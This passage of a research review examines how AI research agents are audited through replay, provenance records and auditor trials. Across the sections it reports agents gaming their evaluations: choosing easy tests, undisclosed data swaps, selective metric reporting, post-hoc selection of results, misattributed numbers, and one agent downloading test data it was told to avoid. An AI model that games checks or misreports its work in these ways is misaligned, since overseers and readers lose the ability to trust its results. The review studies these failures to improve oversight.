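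Comparing restored copies with one another is therefore not enough. The final grade wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because it was the same in every comparison. The script retried failed calls until they worked, so an unexpected failure only delayed it. A language model might read the error message and try something else, but the experiment didn't test this.

A check that a replay matches the original run can also be too strict. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. When they required all printed text, database changes and test results to match, 42 runs passed. Resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were trivial differences in the expiry details of login tokens. When the check ignored printed text,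 66 runs passed without the resets and 70 with them.

Simple runs were also more likely to pass the strict check. Without the resets, all 41 runs with at most one login passed, but only 1 of the 30 runs with more than one login did. An investigator who studied only the runs that passed would learn little about agents that use several apps.

Even a run that passes every check may differ between reconstructions in ways that matter later. The one run with repeated logins that passed had received 20 different login tokens in one reconstruction and the same token every time in the other. When Liu and Lu added a logout to both, the agent lost access in the single-token reconstruction and the app refused its next request. In the other, the request succeeded because an earlier token still worked.

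### Cost, hosted models and actions that last

Testing a correction at each of the nine steps of the drug-trial run, with 20 corrected and 20 placebo continuations per step, would take 360 continuations. The *ReplayRCA* study used 6,258 continuations and 66,074 model calls, and ran its agents on small models to keep this affordable. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) saves computation by editing the history at a single decision point instead of re-running the whole task. According to the paper, a full rerun is also hard to interpret, because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. But a changed decision at one step doesn't show that the final result would have changed.

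Exact replay may be impossible with a commercial model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent the same requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four responses they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four responses is a very small sample, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the service had ignored the seed. An investigator can still compare a hosted model's success rates over many continuations, as the placebo test does, but she can't establish how one run would have gone with the same random draws.

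The environment can be just as hard to restore. Shen and colleagues could replay only 70 of 94 selected runs of their coding agent, because the others printed values that changed each time. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, warns that a replay can diverge when a command depends on the network. *AgentRewind* (2026) lets an agent return to an earlier point but restores only the files it tracks in the agent's working directory. If the drug-trial agent had emailed its report to the trial's doctors at step 9, restoring the files wouldn't unsend the email, and a doctor's reply might already have changed what the agent would do next.

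Investigators can avoid real harm by replacing such tools with simulated ones, as Shah did. *ReplayRCA* runs entirely in a simulation. But the result then applies to an agent that gets simulated replies to its emails, and the real recipients might have answered differently.

Since nobody can take back a real refund or email, Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could prevent failures. A supervising model watched each run, saw every irreversible action before the agent carried it out, and could replace one of them. It had no information about whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 points on causal repair when it diagnosed the failed runs afterwards, but only +30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. The other three models tested in both roles showed no significant difference between them. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to use its one replacement early to make the agent read a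 document or an order, so the agent could still make the same mistake later.

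## Audits of research done by agents

Replay is slow for long tasks. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents wrote scientific papers that took about 14 hours each on average, so 20 continuations from one early step could take days. Readers of such a paper usually want to know first whether it describes what the agent did. An audit tries to check this by comparing the paper with the code the agent ran and the results it stored.

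Each comparison can expose different faults. Comparing the paper with the stored results can show that the paper reports an average of ten experiments when the folder holds nine. Comparing the paper with the code can show that the paper describes a correction that no program applies. Comparing the code with the results can show that a program printed a number somebody had typed into it instead of calculating it.

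In the drug-trial run, an auditor would find that the agent never opened the protocol it cited, but might still accept the dose unit because of the heading "dose_mg".

### Provoking four failures

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) audited Agent Laboratory (from AMD and Johns Hopkins University) and The AI Scientist v2 (from Sakana AI), two systems that carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. They invented a task so that the models couldn't remember answers from their training. Each item was a string of coloured shapes, and the systems had to develop a program that learned a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red", from labelled examples.

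The first possible failure was choosing easy tests. The researchers offered 20 datasets of increasing difficulty under meaningless names and asked each system to pick four. They also showed the systems the best score so far on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. The AI Scientist v2 drew 47.1 per cent of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0 per cent when it didn't see the scores. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4 per cent of the runs where it made a choice.

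The second was using the test answers during development. Machine-learning researchers normally build a program on training data, compare versions on validation data, and use the test data once, for the final measurement. Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels. Even a program that had learned the true rule could then score only about 80 or 70 per cent, so a much higher score would suggest the system had seen the answers.

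The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97 to 100 per cent in 4 of 20 runs. The researchers found no sign that it had looked at the test answers. In these runs and one other, it had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it generated, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in 2 of its 20 runs and didn't disclose it either time. In one of them, it logged faster training or prototyping as the reason, though this may not be the real reason.

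NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports Shah as saying that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. The preprint doesn't establish that. Several of Agent Laboratory's runs reported accuracies close to 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, so the system often reported bad results without disguising them.

The third failure was reporting only the more flattering measure of success. The researchers defined two equally reasonable measures and altered the test labels so that one of them came out lower. Agent Laboratory seemed to respond mainly to the order of the instructions. When the shape-based measure came first, the agent reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it gave the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both measures, but in 30 to 60 per cent of runs, depending on the condition, it used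 some other measure instead.

### Choosing the best result afterwards

The last failure, *post-hoc selection*, is trying several methods, comparing their test scores, and reporting only the best. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 70 per cent, and chance typically moves each test score by about 1 point. The highest of the five scores will average about 71.2 per cent, so reporting only that score would show an improvement that doesn't exist.

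Both systems contain a component that compares finished experiments and chooses which to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave this component sets of five experiments whose training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and had the component choose again. The table shows how often it chose each experiment.

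| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

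Only the test scores changed, so they must have caused the shift. The 200 choices in each column came from 20 projects, each repeated ten times, so the percentages are less precise than they would be with 200 separate projects. But a jump from 0 to 49 per cent is too large for this imprecision to explain.

Both systems give the test scores to the component that makes the selection. A developer could fix this without changing the model by withholding the scores until the selection is final.

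### What auditors miss without the logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could find these failures afterwards. For each failure, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it, so guessing would be right half the time. The auditor, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, judged each project once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

| Failure | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
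|---|---|---|
| Easy or unsuitable tests | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Use of test data in development | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading measure of success | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The paper alone was almost useless to this auditor, though a human expert might have noticed more. With the full record, the auditor caught 78 per cent of the faulty projects but also flagged 30 per cent of the sound ones. If one project in ten had a given fault, it would give about 78 correct warnings and 270 false ones per 1,000 projects, so a warning would be a reason to look more closely but not to reject the paper.

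The test may also have been easier than a real audit. The researchers planted failures by hand where they were rare or absent in the systems' own work, and for leaked test data they edited the logs to match. The comparison also added logs and code at the same time, so their separate contributions can't be measured.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both. Many systems don't yet make this possible for outsiders. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83 per cent released their code but only 38 per cent released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a run.

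Nihar Shah presented the findings at a research-integrity conference in Vancouver on 6 May, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously", according to NDTV, which took the replies from *Science*. He added that such systems already carry warnings that people must supervise every stage. Jeff Clune, a co-author of the 2024 paper on the first AI Scientist, said that its developers don't advocate publishing the output as it is. Sakana AI did not answer Undark's request for comment for *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026).

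These replies don't dispute the results, and they identify a real limit, because the audit tested systems that nobody was supervising. But a supervising scientist would have to check the logs and code, because one who checked only the finished paper would be in the same position as the auditor that did no better than guessing.

### Papers that fail an integrity check

Both systems in that audit date from 2025 and do only machine-learning research. Lee and colleagues tested newer agents on a wider range of subjects. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. All the work could be done in code. The scientists set out what a follow-up had to achieve and what would make it untrustworthy, and the agents received these conditions in advance. The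 agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted any that stopped before finishing.

GPT-6 Astra graded each of the 135 papers four times. Twenty-one passed the integrity check, and none met all of the scientists' conditions. GPT-6 Astra itself wrote 11 of the 21, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. None of the papers by the other six agents passed.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench (2025), which gives agents open-ended machine-learning problems. Its makers found fabricated or invalid results in about 80 per cent of the cases they inspected. That figure includes both numbers that no experiment produced and numbers from badly run experiments, so it doesn't show how often agents invent results.

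The pass rate in *Into the Unknown* is low partly because a paper had to meet every integrity criterion, and there were nearly 18 per paper on average. If a paper had an independent 95 per cent chance of meeting each of 18 criteria, it would pass about 40 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5's papers met about 90 per cent of their criteria on average, but only four of the 15 passed.

To find out what the failures consisted of, Alfaqeeh and colleagues went through the judge's verdicts on individual criteria.

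| What the judge checked | Share of checks failed |
|---|---|
| The paper matches the code | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to stored results | 38% |
| The agent carried out what the paper claims | 26% |
| Comparisons with other methods are honest | 8% |
| The agent did not report selectively | 5% |
| Nobody typed results into the code | 1% |

In two typical failures, one paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the log showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. Lee and colleagues list claims of work that was never done among the most common faults. The claim of a tenth repetition fits that description, although the agent had done most of the work.

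Selective reporting looks rare in the table, but it is also hard to detect. With the full record, Luo and colleagues' auditor identified it less accurately than any other failure. *InnovationEval* (2026), in which the research organisation Epoch AI examined agents' transcripts, found that agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary, the agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they knew what they were doing. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the researchers removed the selection that the task didn't allow.

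### Real numbers from the wrong place

When the judge rules that a number lacks support, its verdict doesn't show whether the number was fabricated or misattributed. To tell these apart, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Annotators saw each number in its sentence or table, along with the three best matches from the agent's result files, and could look at other files.

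| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the result that the paper describes | 158 |
| Found only in results for something else | 47 |
| Not found in the available files | 6 |
| A setting or extraction error, not a result | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the files as a different result. Easily traceable numbers were overrepresented in the sample, and after correcting for this the researchers estimated the share at 81 per cent. One agent, for example, reported a standard deviation from a different experiment as its average error. Another reported a score of 0.9992 for its own method that the files recorded for the competing method.

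The six missing numbers weren't necessarily invented. An agent may have calculated a value without saving it or copied it from an earlier publication.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that misattribution is the more common failure, but their figure probably overstates how common it is. The agents' files hold so many values that an invented number will usually match one by chance. When the researchers added 7 to the last decimal place of reported numbers, 88 per cent of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files. An annotator could easily mistake such a match for a real result taken from the wrong place. In one paper, the reported factor by which a method increased the number of quantum operations was 1.57, and the match in the files was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. The standard deviation and the competitor's score are much more convincing examples of misattribution. Having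 annotators label some altered numbers, without telling them which ones were altered, would show how many of the 47 matches could be accidental.

The simplest automatic check accepts any reported number that appears somewhere in the files. Because the files contain so many numbers, this check accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers in the labelled samples. A fabricated result is therefore harder to catch than it would be in a log as short as the drug-trial one.

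### Checking which result a number belongs to

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the words that label a matching value in the files. It uses no language model and gives the same answer every time. For each match it calculates

score = shared words / (√(words in either) × √(words around the number))

Suppose the regression in the drug-trial run had given a fall of 4.12 points. Suppose also that the sentence in the report has six meaningful words and the label in the results file has five, with four in common. Together they have seven different words, and the score is 4 / (√7 × √6), or about 0.62.

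The checker then repeats the calculation with ten false values close to the real one, such as 4.10 and 4.14. It certifies the real value only if it scores at least 0.12 and higher than every false value. The comparison guards against wrong matches in files with many similar numbers under similar labels, where a false value could also score well.

The checker verifies where a number came from but not whether the analysis was right. In this example it would probably certify 4.12, although the report gives the dose in the wrong unit. The number does come from the regression the report describes, and its label contains "mg".

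The researchers fixed these rules before anyone labeled a number. Leaving out the 45 that weren't results, the checker's verdicts compare with the human labels as follows:

| | Traceable | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 78 | 7 |
| Not certified | 80 | 46 |

Of the 85 certified numbers, 78 (92 per cent) were traceable, with a 95 per cent interval from 84 to 97 per cent. But the checker certifies only about 23 per cent of the numbers in a typical paper, and rejecting every uncertified number in the table would discard 80 traceable numbers to catch 46 unsupported ones.

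The researchers looked at 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases the checker found the right result, but the sentence reported several numbers at once and the extra words lowered the score to just below the threshold. In six cases nearby false values matched equally well, and in the other 18 a different entry in the files had the highest score.

Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognised 95 per cent of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest using the checker to certify what it can and a language model to sort the rest for human review. Of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted in the data kept for testing, 51 were traceable.

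The researchers also ran the checker on 99 papers from the benchmark. On average, it certified 76 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17 per cent for the other seven agents. They attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, because the checker had found about half of the traceable numbers in the labelled samples, both for Sol and for the other agents.

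That comparison doesn't rule out another explanation, that the checker reads some agents' files more easily than others. The researchers had deliberately taken about 40 per cent of each sample from certified numbers, which would make the agents look alike even if they weren't. Overall, the checker finds only about a third of traceable numbers, but to certify 63 per cent of everything Sol reported, with few errors, it must have found more than half of Sol's traceable numbers. So part of the gap may come from how the agents label their results. Clear labels are still useful to an auditor, and the record formats that researchers have proposed to prevent misattribution depend on them.

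### A second judge

The pass rate in *Into the Unknown* depends on the judgement of GPT-6 Astra, which had also written some of the papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again, using the same criteria but different software to run the judge. Claude passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two models disagreed on eight papers, of which Claude passed seven and failed one.

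The judges differed much less on single criteria. On average, the second judge failed 5.4 percentage points fewer criteria per paper, but because one failure is enough to reject a paper, that small difference doubled the number of passes. Each judge was also highly consistent when it graded the same paper more than once, so repeated grading by one model shows that its standards are stable, but not that they are correct. No human expert settled the disagreements, so we don't know which judge was more accurate.

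Either judge might favour agents from its own company. The second judge was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, whose average failure rate fell from 16.7 per cent under the first judge to 8.1 per cent under the second. The rate for OpenAI's agents fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per cent. But the difference in leniency between companies wasn't statistically significant, and the rate for OpenAI's agents was already too low to fall much. Both judges found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' papers, so favouritism by GPT-6 Astra can't fully explain their lead.

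### Matching a published number

These audits compare an agent's paper with the agent's own files. When an agent repeats published research, an auditor can also compare its answer with the published one. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how much a match between the two answers can show.

Their main case was a 2022 astronomy paper about old stars with few heavy elements near the centre of the Milky Way. The paper gave the spread of the stars' distances from the centre as about 2.7 kiloparsecs (roughly 8,800 light years). The agents repeatedly found the same general pattern but a different spread. They also couldn't recover the original sample. The stated selection rules gave them nearly 30,000 stars, but the published analysis had used about 18,000 to 20,000.

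The researchers identified three choices that the paper hadn't fully specified:

- which stars to include (three options)
- whether to leave out the sky near the plane of the galaxy (two options)
- whether to correct a small known error in the satellite's measurements of parallax, the apparent shift in a star's position that reveals its distance (two options)

They fixed all 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations beforehand, without using the published value as a target, and then ran every one. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and one was about 2.70.

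A match of this kind is weak evidence that the agents recovered the original reasoning. Twelve results spread evenly over that range would lie about 0.12 kiloparsecs apart, so one would fall within about 0.06 kiloparsecs of any published value in the range. Two wrong choices could also cancel out, for instance if the wrong set of stars made the spread too large and a missing correction made it too small. And an agent can pick the right correction from a list of two options without having any reason to think these stars need it.

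The combination that matched included the parallax correction, and the paper had stated its size, 0.02 thousandths of an arcsecond. The agents had read this number but hadn't used it in the calculation. Wang and colleagues report that the system connected the number to the calculation only after the 12 runs showed how much the correction mattered. But the researchers had already listed the correction among the choices to vary, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents would have discovered its importance on their own.

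Varying the choices is still a useful audit because it shows how much the answer depends on each of them. Such audits may be needed often. Wang and colleagues had agents examine 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*, with a human expert reviewing the findings, and judged that 11 left open at least one choice needed to reach the published number. They caution that this doesn't make the papers wrong. The 12 combinations concern only one quantity in one paper, and the preprint still has blanks where the models' names and settings should be.

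An agent that knew the published value could run all 12 combinations and report only the one that matched. Its paper would look like an exact reproduction, and the checker could certify the number because it would come from the run the paper described. An auditor would need the records of the other 11 runs to see that the agent had chosen its method to match the published value.

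## Interviews with scientists and trials of traceable records

An auditor can check only what an agent's record contains. In November 2026, Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* described what researchers say they would want to check. Other groups have designed records that would make such checks easier, and one has tested its design.

### What 17 scientists want to check

Ai2, which develops AI models and scientific tools, interviewed 17 US researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. It found them through a network set up during earlier survey work. The researchers discussed tools they already used and more independent agents they expected to use later.

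Several of the scientists already compared AI-generated answers with the original publications. They worried about confident answers with subtle mistakes, and about tools that retrieve only studies that favour a hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that checking the answer isn't enough, because researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for, and what information it accessed.

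Omissions are the hardest of these to check. The drug-trial log includes the list of files from step 1, so a reader could notice that the agent never opened two of them, but a literature search produces no list of everything the agent should have found.

The interviewees didn't agree on which tasks to keep for themselves. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) mentions a biologist who wouldn't use AI to generate research ideas and an anthropologist who saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. An early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. Some researchers welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but worried about confidentiality and fairness if it reviewed other people's unpublished work. Descriptions of methods may be riskier to delegate than they seem, since agents'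 papers often don't match their code.

Ai2 calls the study exploratory, and 17 interviews can show that a concern exists but not how common it is. If a fifth of all scientists had a worry, a random sample of 17 would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁷). If 5 per cent had it, the chance would be 58 per cent. A random sample this size would therefore probably turn up the most widespread concerns, but this sample wasn't random, and people who join such a network may think about AI more than their colleagues do.

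Scientists' behaviour can also differ from what they say they want. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists exchanged with ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, for example by asking for a correction. They did so more often when a request needed more expertise. All three researchers have ties to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The figure doesn't count checks made by opening the original paper, so it doesn't measure how often scientists check answers.

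*From Overload to Insights* (2026) studied an agent that helps scientists analyse complex data. Participants were willing to rely on the agent when it cited sources, explained what it was doing and let them intervene. These features earned their trust, but they do not show that an agent deserves it. The drug-trial agent also cited a source and gave an explanation, and both were misleading.

### Who answers for the result

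In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) argue that an agent can't be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible for its contribution. In their view, the scientists who use it must oversee it carefully, disclose accurately what it did, and answer questions about the research from other scientists and the public.

Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, accepts that an AI system can't answer for a paper, but denies that the sciences require authors to do so. Large collaborations seem to support him, since few of their members could defend every part of a paper. One of his suggestions is to require each author to take responsibility only for their own intellectual contribution. This disagreement is mostly about who deserves to be named as an author. Even if journals dropped responsibility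 as a condition of authorship, somebody would still have to respond to a reader who thinks the result is wrong.

It is less clear what that person owes the reader when she can't trace the cause. Suppose a reviewer asks the scientist in charge of the drug trial why the report gives the dose in milligrams. She can open the data dictionary, see that the unit is wrong and correct the report without knowing why the agent wrote milligrams. Scientists already vouch for colleagues' work in this way, by checking the work without examining their motives.

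Sometimes the agent's reason does affect what a result means. At step 4 the agent dropped incomplete records. The analysis may be sound if it dropped them because they were incomplete, but if it had tried the regression both ways and dropped them because the effect then looked larger, the result would overstate the evidence. The scientist can't settle this by reading the agent's stated reason, but she can repeat the analysis with the records included and publish both results. Readers can then see how much the result depends on dropping the records, whatever the agent's reason was.

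So accountability plausibly requires her to check the claims against their sources, test the choices that could have changed the answer, and admit what she couldn't establish. She could do that for nine steps. But *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) points out that research agents make thousands of decisions without human involvement, so she would need a record that helps her find the few that matter.

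### From a list of calls to a record of claims

The most common record is an *activity log*. It lists each model call and tool call in order, with inputs, outputs and timing, and shows which calls took place inside others. A developer can use it to find which call failed. But someone who wants to check one sentence in a report has to search the whole log for anything that might support it.

A *provenance record* tracks the products of the work instead of the calls. The usual standard is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Its three basic kinds of item are *entities*, such as files and tables; *activities*, which use some entities and generate others; and *agents*, which can be people, organisations or software. For step 3 of the drug-trial run, a PROV record would show that an activity called "rename column" used the original data file and generated the saved copy. Links like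 this would lead from the report back through the regression to the original file, but none would lead to the protocol.

That is more useful than a list of calls, but a typical provenance record links the whole report to the whole regression table rather than a specific sentence to a specific number. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) object in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that such records help people reproduce a workflow but don't show why a particular claim is correct.

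In August 2026, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, proposed a record that treats each claim as a product in its own right. A system would build it as follows:

1. It gives every file, table, figure and draft a permanent identifier and stores a hash, a short code computed from the contents that reveals any later change.
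2. For each new product, it records the operation that made it and the earlier products it came from, called its parents.
3. It extracts each scientific claim from the draft and gives the claim its own identifier.
4. It links the claim to its evidence, if possible down to the exact value used and the reason that value supports the claim.
5. A checker compares the two and records a verdict, such as "supported" or "contradicted", along with the checker's version.

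The system only adds entries, so a corrected claim appears after the original instead of replacing it. If somebody hides private data, the record still shows that the data existed, so a reviewer can tell private evidence from missing evidence. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, a draft gives a score of 87.4 but the linked results contain 84.7, so the checker records a failure. A reviewer can ask for all failed claims without reading the rest of the log.

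The record keeps a claim's support separate from its parentage, because a sentence can come from an earlier draft without the data supporting it. For the drug-trial report, it might hold the following:

| Claim | Linked evidence | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure falls by 4 points per 100 units of dose | Regression table from step 6 | The value matches, and the table's parents lead back to the original data file |
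| The doses are in milligrams | Heading "dose_mg" in the saved file | The heading matches, but the file's parent has a column headed only "dose" |
| The protocol gives doses in milligrams | The trial protocol | No step opened the protocol |

To catch the milligram error, a checker would have to trace the file back to its parent and notice that the unit first appeared when the agent renamed the column.

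PROV could also hold much of this, because an entity can be a single claim, and Yin and colleagues describe how to export their records to it. They mainly add a shared convention. Laboratories can already store a claim's evidence in a file name or a comment, but each does it differently, so an outside reviewer can't search them all in the same way.

The links between claims and evidence are the weak part of the design. Ordinary code can record which files the agent opened, but somebody has to decide which of those files supports a claim. If the agent decides, the link is another statement that may be false, like the misattributed numbers in agents' papers. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their record doesn't prevent fabrication and that its value depends on the quality of the checkers.

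They haven't tested whether it helps. They suggest comparing it with the best existing records and measuring how long reviewers take to find unsupported claims with and without it. They also leave open how finely to divide an agent's work, since a record of every temporary file would be too large to use.

### Measuring whether a reader can check a report

In February 2026, Rasheed and colleagues proposed four measures of *claim-level auditability*, meaning how easily a reader can check each claim in a report. They represent a report's provenance as a graph running from sources through the agent's reasoning steps to claims.

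| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to a source ÷ all claims |
| Provenance soundness | Claim–source pairs in which the source supports the claim ÷ all claim–source pairs |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report mentions ÷ all conflicts between its sources |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to check a claim |

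For soundness, each pair of a claim *c* and a source *s* it cites gets a score *v*(*c*, *s*) between 0 and 1 for how strongly the source implies the claim. The pair counts as supported if its score is above a threshold, which is 0.5 in the paper's example. A higher threshold gives a lower soundness result for the same report.

Suppose a report makes 20 claims. Four cannot be traced to any source. Fifteen cite one source each, and the source supports the claim in nine of those cases. The last claim cites five papers, all of which support it.

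Coverage = 16/20 = 80%

Soundness = (9 + 5)/(15 + 5) = 14/20 = 70%

Only ten of the 20 claims, or 50 per cent, have a source that supports them. Neither measure gives that figure, because coverage doesn't measure whether the source is right and soundness is calculated from pairs rather than claims. If the last claim cited one paper instead of five, soundness would drop to 10/16, or 62.5 per cent, although the report would be just as well supported. An agent could raise its soundness by adding references to claims that nobody doubts. Reporting the share of all claims with at least one supporting source would remove that incentive.

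In Rasheed and colleagues' graph, a source is external evidence that nothing else in the graph leads to. The file with the heading "dose_mg" therefore can't be a source, because the agent made it from another file. The path for the claim about milligrams has to continue to the original data file, which gives no unit, so the pair fails. The rule would catch the drug-trial error if whoever builds the graph applies it strictly.

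These measures are also only a proposal. Rasheed and colleagues illustrate them with an invented report of three claims and four sources, in which coverage rises from 0.33 to 1 and soundness from 0.25 to 1 once the agent records its reasoning explicitly. The example shows how the measures are meant to work, but it isn't evidence that real agents would achieve the same improvement.

### A trial with falsified claims

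*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that keeps structured records, and a test of whether auditors could use them. A directing agent sends queries to specialised agents that write code, analyse data or search the literature. Each query has its own entry in the record, with the resulting report and a copy of the code at that point. Between rounds of work, a scientist chooses the next hypothesis and can question an *audit agent*, which reads the whole record.

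The trial used DiscoveryAgent, a second AI research system called Kosmos, and a general coding agent. Each had built a program to classify variable stars, which are stars whose brightness changes. The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They did this with five different selections of claims. Auditing agents then had to identify the false claims and cite evidence from the system's record.

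The score was F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × errors found / (2 × errors found + false alarms + errors missed)

An auditor that finds 24 of the 25 false claims and wrongly flags one true claim scores 48/50, or 0.96. The auditor GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's records and scored lower on those of Kosmos and the coding agent. The auditors GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna nearly matched Sol on DiscoveryAgent's records but fell further behind on the other two. The advantage of DiscoveryAgent's records remained after the researchers allowed for the difficulty and type of the altered claims.

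When Sol had only the report, its scores were much lower:

| System | F1 from the report alone |
|---|---|
| DiscoveryAgent | 0.268 |
| Kosmos | 0.135 |
| Coding agent | 0.315 |

Sol probably flagged very few claims. Finding four of the 25 with no false alarms, for example, gives a score of 0.28. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims without reading them would score 0.67, so Sol's scores don't mean that it was worse than guessing.

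The errors that auditors missed suggest why structure helped. The Kosmos report gave data coverage as 58.7 per cent, when the true value was 44.3. Three of the six auditors missed this error because the real number was in another output, which the relevant summary pointed to. In the coding agent's report, the researchers had deleted a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data. All three auditors missed the omission. The evidence was in the record, but it was scattered across separate experiments.

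The trial measures whether a report agrees with its record. Queen and colleagues distinguish this from scientific correctness. They altered the reports and left the records intact. If somebody changed the drug-trial result from 4 points to 6, an auditor could look up the regression and find the error. Comparing the report with the record would not reveal the milligram error, because the false heading is part of the record and the report agrees with it. The trial also covered only one task, and DiscoveryAgent's own developers ran it.

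They then gave eight people an hour each to find errors in a paper about one of the system's runs. All eight had the paper and the code, and four also had the full record and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code | With record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

The difference is large, but it doesn't show that the record caused it, because the second group also had an AI assistant and the first group apparently didn't. Some of the planted errors may have contradicted only the agent's logs, in which case the first group couldn't have found them. Giving a third group an assistant but only the paper and code would separate these explanations. The 19 reports in the second group that matched no planted error could be false alarms or real faults in the paper.

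During development, an audit agent also found a problem that nobody had planted. It noticed that DiscoveryAgent had been using stored predictions about protein mutations, traced them to a download of test data that the system had been told to avoid, and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers restored the state from just before that round, blocked the relevant web addresses and let the work continue. This is the study's most persuasive result on tracing, because the agent could follow the record from a suspicious result to the action that introduced it.

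### Why the agent chose one file and not another

The record could not show why DiscoveryAgent downloaded data it was supposed to avoid. Similarly, a complete record of the drug-trial run would not show why the agent never opened the data dictionary.

Rasheed and colleagues want records to include the agent's reasoning steps, each labelled as a deduction, an induction or a synthesis. But a model writes those steps, and hint tests show that written reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer. An audit agent that answers "Why did you run this analysis?" from the record can only pass on the reasons another model wrote down, or guess at other reasons.

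Even a file that the agent opened may have had no effect on its answer. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested agents based on Claude models on 18 scientific data-analysis tasks. They answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly with the data and 83 per cent without, presumably because they already knew or could guess many of the findings. The agents may still have used the data when they had them, so the researchers also reversed the evidence. The agents often noticed the change but kept their original answer. A provenance record would then show an unbroken path from the answer to a file that didn't determine it.

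Rasheed and colleagues define research as auditable only if reviewers can check its claims without rerunning the experiments. That standard is reasonable for checking whether a source supports a claim, but an investigator who wants to know why the agent chose that source has to run the agent again. She could restore the drug-trial run to step 1, rename the data dictionary "units", and compare how often the agent opens it with how often it does so in unedited replays. If the agent opens the renamed file much more often, the original name was part of the reason it didn't open the file.

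## Agents as stand-ins for people in experiments

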